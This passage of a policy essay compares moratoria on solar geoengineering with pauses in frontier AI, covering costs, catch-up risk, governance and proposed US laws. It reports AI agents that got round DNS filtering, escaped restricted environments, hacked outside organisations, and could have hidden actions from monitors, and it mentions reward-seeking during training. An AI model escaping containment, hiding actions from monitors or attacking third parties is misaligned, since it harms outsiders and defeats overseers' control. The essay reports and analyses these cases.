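The new monitoring slows OpenAI down more than the pause did. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it covers. With a fixed stock of chips, that leaves 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%, of the computing for the work itself. Over a year, this is like stopping those models for nearly nine weeks.

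The August measures did not prevent the September incident. According to TechSpot, a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address book, and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a question it was trying to answer. OpenAI then assigned teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found further flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool used across the internet. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February without recognising it as a security problem, but had not released a new version.

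Training resumed on 1 October. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed separate weaknesses they had found in a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

Competitors carried on. In August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This claim is hard to accept, because TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. A pause by one company can give it time to repair its defences, but it does not slow the industry much.

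### The case for waiting

Supporters of a moratorium usually argue that the harm may be irreversible, that nobody can find out about it safely, and that the world can afford to wait. A rough formula shows how these claims fit together. If *p*₀ is the chance of disaster when people go ahead now, and *p*₁ is the chance when they wait first, then waiting is worthwhile if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × harm > cost of waiting

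An irreversible harm is larger because nobody can end it early. If people could learn safely as they went, they could reduce the risk without waiting.

Irreversibility is a strong argument against a large SAI programme but a weak argument against a small one. A programme that cools the planet by 0.3 °C or less could stop at any time without causing termination shock, although any extinctions would be permanent. The better objection to a small global test is that nobody can ask everyone for consent. Whether an AI mistake can be reversed depends on how the model is released and what it can do. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and nobody could reverse the release of a system able to prevent its own shutdown, which no model has done. But the escapes of July and September show that keeping a model inside the company does not reliably keep mistakes reversible.

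Some questions about each technology can be studied safely, such as how droplets grow or what faults a contained model has. The case for a moratorium on cooling the planet or training a much more capable model is therefore stronger than the case for one on small releases of material or further tests of an existing model.

The extra warming caused by delaying SAI is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a programme would offset half of future warming, as Keith and MacMartin proposed, and governments start it ten years late. For as long as the programme keeps growing, the planet would be 0.125 °C warmer than without the delay, which equals five years of warming at the present rate. The extra heat would kill people and damage crops, and could push an ice sheet or a coral reef past the point of recovery.

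Reflective expects stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) to need 10 to 22 years of research before any cooling begins, so a ten-year moratorium on large-scale use would cause little or no delay if research continued. A ten-year ban on outdoor experiments would delay the earliest possible start by most of a decade. Anyone who thinks the world may need SAI in the 2040s therefore has good reason to oppose a ban on experiments, but much less reason to oppose a moratorium on deployment.

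The cost of pausing AI is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what the next models would achieve. People could go on using the existing ones, so the loss is only the extra benefit of better models, delayed by the length of the pause. Suppose that better models would lead to treatments saving a million lives a year. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion of them by at least

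1 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.012 percentage points

On the far more optimistic assumption that AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, the figure rises to about 0.7 percentage points. People who also count future generations will accept much longer delays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years.

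These thresholds are low enough that a pause is easy to defend if it reduces the risk at all, so the main dispute is over whether it would.

### Halts that prevent their own end

If people learn nothing during a moratorium, it achieves nothing unless something else improves, such as emissions or institutions. This is the most serious objection to halting a technology whose dangers appear only at full scale, because the halt also prevents the experience that could justify lifting the moratorium.

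Gilman wants more than 90% confidence about regional effects, from research checked against observations, but his moratorium would allow only experiments that do not alter the climate. If Reflective is right that real progress on the monsoon would take decades of cooling, nobody could meet his condition without breaking the moratorium. The "adequate scientific basis" of 2010 has the same problem if it requires confidence about the monsoon, though governments could interpret it more leniently.

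Campaigners for non-use can accept all this, because they want the halt to be permanent. People who want a temporary halt should set conditions for lifting it that researchers can meet while it lasts. For SAI, these might include measured droplet sizes, tested reaction rates for ozone, a working monitoring network, and an agreed plan to compensate countries that lose rain. Governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty about the monsoon to accept.

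A moratorium may not end even if the conditions for lifting it are achievable. In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling from 1986 and promised a full scientific assessment by 1990. Scientists could count whales without any hunting, and in 1994 the Commission accepted a method for calculating safe catches. The halt is still in force because many members oppose whaling however many whales there are. Conservationists may welcome this, but the halt has lasted longer than some countries wanted, and Japan left the Commission in 2019.

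In 1974 biologists paused some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different species. They resumed the following year under stricter safety rules, which included using bacteria bred to be unable to survive outside the laboratory. An AI developer can take a similar approach by working with smaller or better-contained models, but SAI can only be tried in the real atmosphere.

An AI pause can therefore leave more room for learning. OpenAI's September halt covered evaluations and the use of tools, but the company still set agents against its own defences to decide when to restart. Exempting the tests that would justify resuming an activity is sensible, and other pauses could do the same. OpenAI's tests could show only whether systems like those agents could escape, though, and the next model may be better at escaping.

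Pausing the use of a technology can also prevent people from discovering its faults. Some employees' use of OpenAI's long-running model revealed the failures that led the company to withdraw it in July 2026. The growth of reward-seeking during o3's training suggests that studying weaker models cannot show everything about stronger ones. A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe could therefore last indefinitely if they can study only much weaker systems.

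### What builds up during an AI pause

Some critics argue that a pause could be more dangerous than no pause. If governments banned training runs above the present size for two years, factories would go on making chips and researchers would go on finding better methods. When the ban ended, developers could make in one step an advance that would otherwise have taken several generations of models. They would have no intermediate models to learn from, so the first problem they failed to foresee might be a very large one.

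In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods were reducing the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Taking the lower figure for computing, the effective size of a run grows by 4 × 3 = 12 times a year, or 144 times in two years. A developer that trained a new model every six months would reach that 144-fold increase in four steps of about 3.5 times each, but after a two-year pause it might do so in a single step.

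In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy reproduced the full GPT-2 model for $672, about one seventy-fourth of what Brown University researchers had spent on their copy in 2019. A limit on computation would therefore weaken every year, since developers could train better models without exceeding it.

*Pacing the Frontier* reports that leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If a pause stopped developers from training larger models but let them use existing ones to look for better methods, methods could improve even faster during the pause than before it. A pause would therefore have to cover automated research as well, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

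But the price of reproducing GPT-2 fell while companies were racing to build larger models, and their spending paid for many of the better chips and software that Karpathy used. A credible two-year ban would discourage some of that spending, although companies would still need chips to serve their users. If computing and methods each improved only twofold a year, the jump would be 16-fold rather than 144-fold. Engineers would also gain fewer skills, because they learn to manage very large training runs by carrying them out.

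The argument is also easy to overstate. Even if developers caught up completely, they would end up roughly where they would have been without the pause, and they would get there later. Safety researchers would have had two more years with the old models. The danger lies in the size of the last step, which governments could limit. If they let training runs grow no faster after the pause than before it, developers would stay two years behind their old path and would have to pass through the intermediate sizes. Such a limit would need the same inspectors as the pause, and it would have to hold when companies were most eager to make up lost time.

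No developer has paused long enough to test any of this. OpenAI's two halts lasted less than four weeks in total, and the company spent much of that time on security. The catch-up argument is a good reason to plan how a pause ends, but it isn't enough on its own to justify rejecting one.

Catch-up resembles termination shock. In both cases, something builds up behind a barrier and comes through quickly when the barrier goes, and a longer wait makes the effect larger. Both become less dangerous if people reduce the buildup or remove the barrier slowly. This likeness is an inference, and it has limits. The hidden warming arrives automatically once the sulfate has fallen out, whereas a model 144 times larger arrives only if a company decides to train it, pays for it and runs its data centres for months, which gives a government time to intervene.

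Termination shock follows when people stop using SAI, whereas catch-up follows when they stop holding AI back. The end of a long moratorium on SAI would be a closer counterpart to catch-up. Forty years of waiting would add 1 °C of warming at the present rate, and frightened governments might then try to remove all of it within a year or two. Such a sudden start would weaken the monsoons far more per degree than a gradual one. A moratorium on SAI would therefore also need to limit how fast anyone may begin when it ends, and governments would find that limit much easier to agree on before the emergency than during it.

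## Who may decide to run a test on everyone?

Someone must have the authority to decide whether SAI may begin and to limit how fast anyone may begin it. If only full-scale use can show what a technology does, the people exposed become subjects of an experiment they cannot leave. An experimenter could claim the right to go ahead on four main grounds: every subject has consented, a government has approved, governments have agreed among themselves, or the experimenter will pay for any damage.

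### Consent, approval, agreement and compensation

The demand for individual consent comes from medicine. In 1947, after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, American judges set out the Nuremberg Code, which makes a subject's voluntary consent essential. Applied to the atmosphere, this rule would give everyone a veto. If one person in a million refused, about 8,200 people would block a global test. Some people would welcome that, but the rule favors whatever is already happening. It would forbid cooling without everyone's consent while allowing warming to continue, though nobody asked farmers in the Sahel whether they consented to it. This objection to a veto is weaker for AI, because refusing the next model leaves people with today's models rather than a worsening climate.

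Governments often approve risks that some of their citizens reject, for example when they license a nuclear power station. In a democracy those citizens can at least vote the government out, but people in other countries can't. India has the largest population of any country, yet even a unanimous Indian decision to cool the planet would leave more than four-fifths of humanity without a say. An American regulator who approved an AI model would likewise be deciding for people abroad who will encounter its output.

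An international agreement would cover more of the people exposed. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) uses three Cold War precedents to study who controls such decisions, including atmospheric nuclear testing, which spread fallout around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop these tests in 1963, but France carried on until 1974 and China until 1980. Any one country can block a treaty that needs everyone's signature, but without that requirement the most determined countries can stay outside.

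Recent climate diplomacy gives little reason to expect governments to agree. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that the UN climate conference in Antalya closed in November 2026 without agreeing its main decision. It also describes research finding that international law already weighs against solar geoengineering. Non-use would then be the default while governments disagree, although a supporter of SAI could answer that precaution applies to unchecked warming too.

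The last ground is a promise to compensate anyone harmed. Compensation lets a project proceed without everyone's agreement and gives its operator a reason to be careful. But the American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists responsibility for damage among the open questions about solar geoengineering. Drought victims would first have to prove that SAI flights caused the drought, and even undisputed responsibility doesn't guarantee payment. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. A tribunal later awarded the islanders more than $2 billion, but its fund had started with only $150 million.

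Liability also deters too little when the harm could exceed everything the operator owns, and it cannot compensate people who are killed. If an AI company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. The company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth.

### The free-driver problem

A familiar problem in climate policy is free riding, in which each country hopes others will pay to cut emissions. SAI is cheap enough to create the opposite problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman named the free-driver problem in 2015, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026). *Challenges and Opportunities of Solar Geoengineering for Climate Governance* (Furini and Finus, 2026) defines it as one nation or a small group starting solar geoengineering without the consent of the international community.

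In a made-up example with three countries, if the flights were free, country A would want no cooling, B would want 0.4 °C and C would want 1.1 °C. Each country loses $100 billion a year multiplied by the square of the gap, in degrees, between that amount and the cooling it gets. The flights cost $20 billion a year per degree of cooling.

| Cooling | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Flights | Total per year |
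|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $16 billion | $121 billion | $0 | $137 billion |
| 0.4 °C, B's choice | $16 billion | $0 | $49 billion | $8 billion | $73 billion |
| 1.0 °C, C's choice | $100 billion | $36 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion | $157 billion |

C stops at 1.0 °C because the last tenth of a degree would cost $2 billion and save it only $1 billion. By acting alone, C gains $100 billion a year, but the three countries together end up worse off than with no SAI.

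A majority vote would settle on roughly 0.4 °C, which is close to the best result for the group. But C would gain $36 billion a year by adding another 0.6 °C, and A and B could not easily reverse that cooling without releasing something that warms the planet. The extra cooling would cost A and B a combined $120 billion a year, so they could pay C to stop or threaten it with sanctions worth more than $36 billion.

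They could also cut their emissions, because C would want less SAI in a cooler world. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues call this an anti-driver incentive. In their model, the threat of SAI may raise or lower the emissions cuts that countries make on their own, depending on how much the driver's choice would hurt the others. *The Geoengineering Put* suggests that the threat might instead lead other countries to deploy SAI together before C acts alone. A country's ability to deploy SAI can therefore affect the global temperature even before the country uses it.

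### Who could afford to be the driver?

In the example, C needs only money. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in November 2026, reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. The 2025 paper by Horton and colleagues explains in detail why paying for the flights would not be enough.

They consider a programme that cools the planet by 1 °C by 2050, which they think is too fast to be sensible but use as an outer bound. It would inject 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulfur a year (2 to 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide), using from under a hundred to several hundred aircraft of a kind that does not exist yet. Only ten countries have companies that could probably build the fleet: the United States, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. These companies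 depend on their governments for contracts and finance, so a billionaire could not simply order the aircraft against a government's wishes. The operator would also need airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. Six of the ten countries already have access to such bases.

A country determined to deploy solar geoengineering alone would have to withstand other countries' reactions. SRM360 expects unilateral deployment to look illegitimate and says it could provoke economic sanctions, diplomatic isolation and perhaps military strikes. Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could go ahead despite strong opposition. They think it is impossible to know in the abstract whether either could stop the other.

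This is a good answer to the idea that any hot, desperate country could set the world's temperature. In the made-up example, sanctions costing C more than $100 billion a year would wipe out its gain, and the $20 billion cost of the flights would hardly matter.

But the finding covers one very demanding programme. A slower one would need fewer aircraft and might meet less resistance. Existing large aircraft can already reach the stratosphere at high latitudes, so more countries might be able to run a polar programme. The strong-opposition test also excludes help from allies. India could build the aircraft, and a group of countries suffering from extreme heat might support India.

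Even if fewer countries could lead such an effort, that does not give the others a say in it. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people. Horton and colleagues recommend talks between the two governments and meaningful representation for other countries, especially poorer ones. They leave open what would happen if those countries said no.

The two governments may also want security or prestige as well as a particular temperature. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, writes that Washington and Beijing are beginning to treat atmospheric modification as a matter of national security. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, argues that a conspicuous programme could signal a country's power, which would make larger deployments more likely. A government seeking prestige might keep adding cooling past the point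 where C would stop.

*A Planetary Cooling Hose (2025)* argues, by contrast, that a hose to the stratosphere would be so cheap that governments would no longer be the only gatekeepers. One group could build a prototype for tens of millions of dollars, and others could test and operate it. Most groups would never try, but the more groups there are, the more likely it is that one will. If each group has an independent 1% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 2% for two groups, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The argument is sound if the hose works, but nobody has built one that reaches the stratosphere. Horton and colleagues find a rough consensus that aircraft are the most likely method. A working hose would also stay in one place, where a hostile government could find it and cut it.

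### Companies and balloons

Private ventures have so far done far more to raise the question of permission than to cool the planet. According to Scientific American's *It's Time to Engineer the Sky*, Make Sunsets charged $10 to release a gram of sulfur dioxide, which it said would offset a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Cooling the planet by 1 °C takes about 10 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, which at that price would cost $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy. Aircraft could release it for roughly a third of a cent per gram.

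Many small operators could conceivably do the cooling. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, explore whether non-state groups could do it with many small high-altitude balloons. If each balloon carried a kilogram, 1 °C of cooling would take about 27 million launches a day, so a government would have plenty of time to notice.

Stardust Solutions is a more serious case because it wants to supply governments rather than bypass them. Its staff contribute to published research, and *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) discloses that three of its authors are affiliated with the company. This research helps outsiders judge the particles, but it doesn't settle who may release them. The chief executive has promised to wait for governments' approval, but the value of that promise depends on which governments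 must approve and how many.

Selling cooling would also give the company a reason to argue for starting early and against stopping. Cooling has no natural market, because a seller cannot cool one customer's country and leave the neighbours warm, so somebody would have to create a buyer. A government contract would do that, and so would a rule that let oil producers count cooling against their emissions, which *A Planetary Cooling Hose* mentions as a possibility.

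A government contract could be large. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which designs a system for several states to run together, estimates that offsetting roughly two-thirds of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide would cost about $100 billion a year. For comparison, Horton and colleagues put Russia's entire military spending in 2023 at about $109 billion. The $100 billion estimate is for manufactured particles and assumes that making them accounts for most of the cost, so sulfur could be much cheaper.

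### Negotiating in a simulated crisis

The crisis simulations that ARIA funded are the nearest thing to a trial of international agreement on SAI. In each two-day simulation, players represented governments with their own aims and red lines. No group reached agreement, and players gave more weight to sovereignty and rivalry than to the climate. Misinformation made agreement harder, and countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves could not take part on equal terms.

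The players' failure to agree in two days proves little, since real treaties take years. The players were also academics, campaigners and policy experts, who might be less willing to compromise on a core demand than diplomats with other interests to bargain over. The subjects they argued about are more informative. If governments care mainly about sovereignty and rivals, better estimates of rainfall may not bring them closer to agreement.

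The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) reaches a similar view from four scenarios set in 2036. In one, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can tell whether the accusation is true. The Centre concludes that independent monitoring would be useful to countries whether or not they support SAI, and that states without their own experts may negotiate from a weaker position. *From Particles to Policy* proposes tagging manufactured particles so that inspectors can tell whose they are. Tagging would help partners check on one another, but a secret programme would leave its particles untagged.

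So giving every country a vote would be only a partial remedy. A government cannot judge a proposal if it has to rely on the deployer's own models to predict what will happen to its monsoon.

### The race between AI developers

An AI company that holds back a model loses sales immediately, and its rivals may gain them. In another made-up example, two companies are each ready to release a new model. If both release now, each earns $10 billion. If both wait six months to gather evidence, each earns $9 billion. If only one waits, it earns $4 billion and the other earns $15 billion. Each company earns $6 billion more by releasing, whatever its rival does.

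Suppose also that each early release causes an expected $3 billion of harm to outsiders, which waiting would prevent. The two companies still release early, even though the total net benefit, counting that harm, is $14 billion if they release and $18 billion if they wait.

Making the companies pay for the harm doesn't solve the problem. If its rival releases, a company would still keep $7 billion by releasing too and only $4 billion by waiting, because $5 billion of the $6 billion gained by releasing comes from the rival. Full liability would, however, make both companies prefer a rule that required them both to wait, since each would then keep $9 billion instead of $7 billion. This may help explain why executives who continue to release models also ask governments to slow everybody down.

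Real companies have more freedom than the two in the example. Some customers will pay for reliability, and OpenAI briefly paused some of its own work twice in 2026.

### The White House Accord and three proposals in Congress

The American government has begun by asking AI companies for voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external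 auditor* (December 2026).

A shared deadline helps when companies are competing, because no signatory falls behind the others by meeting it. But the order is awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors will also work for the companies they examine. Because the commitment is voluntary, it gives nobody outside a company the legal power to stop a release. It also doesn't cover developers that did not sign, including those in China.

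Three proposals in Congress would create that power. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how much else they require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
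- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act's requirement matters most when evidence is scarce. Missing evidence delays a release if the company needs approval, but lets it go ahead if the government must show that the model is dangerous before blocking it. Requiring the government to show danger works badly for harms that appear only in wide use, because the proof does not exist until people have been exposed. But a regulator that required proof about such harms before approval could never approve a new model.

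The government could limit growth without proving that any particular model was dangerous, which avoids some of this difficulty. Evaluators inside companies could also check the models that staff use before release, since a rule that applied only to release would miss them.

None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the effective size of training runs keeps growing about twelvefold a year, as Epoch AI's 2024 estimates implied, it will grow about fortyfold in that time, and a regulator designed around today's models would start work on very different ones.

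### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to hold OpenAI liable for the July break-in at Hugging Face. It sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

Investigators have already traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, whereas a victim of SAI would find tracing the harm to its source the hardest problem. The argument will probably be about what OpenAI should have expected. Developers had known for years that capable agents might escape a test, which helps California. A harm that appears only at full scale would be harder to punish on this theory the first time it occurred, because the defendant could reply that no smaller test had given any warning.

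Lawmakers can close this gap by making developers pay even for harm they could not have foreseen. Liability for "unintended actions", as in the SAFE AI Act, might do so if the final wording does not require proof of carelessness. But even such a rule applies only after the damage is done, and people outside the United States would have to find a court willing to hear their case.

### What the incentives do to a rule about waiting

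| | SAI | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could deploy it | About ten countries for a fast 1 °C programme, and two against strong opposition | Many companies, in several countries |
| Who pays | Governments, if they choose to | Users and investors, already |
| Gain from moving first | Control over the amount of cooling, and perhaps prestige | Revenue and customers taken from rivals |
| Cost of waiting a year | About 0.01 °C of extra warming if the programme would offset half of future warming | Lost sales for any company that waits alone |
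| What happens if nobody decides | No deployment | More releases |

This comparison is an inference, since the studies examine the free driver and the AI race separately. It suggests that a "wait for the evidence" rule is much easier to keep for SAI than for AI. Suppose each actor has an independent 90% chance of obeying the rule. Two actors would both obey it 81% of the time, but ten would all obey it only 35% of the time. An AI company that sees a rival break the rule also has a reason to break it too within weeks, while a country that saw a neighbour start SAI might already have all the cooling it wanted.

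SAI's advantage may not last. In the made-up example, C gains more from acting alone when it wants more cooling, and it would want more as warming continued. If it wanted 1.5 °C of cooling instead of 1.1 °C, acting alone would gain it $196 billion a year, almost twice as much. Sanctions that deter a country in 2030 might fail to deter it in 2050. A company with a finished product and allies in government could weaken the rule sooner.

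The rule also fails differently for the two technologies. Waiting provides no direct evidence about how SAI would affect monsoons, so whoever has authority will eventually have to refuse for good or approve a first stage without that evidence. AI companies usually keep releasing models while researchers gather evidence, so the evidence arrives steadily but mostly concerns models that a billion people have already used. A rule could make use of that evidence by letting people keep using existing models while requiring approval for each larger one. It would have to bind every leading developer at the same time, because a company that waited alone would lose customers without protecting the public from the risk.
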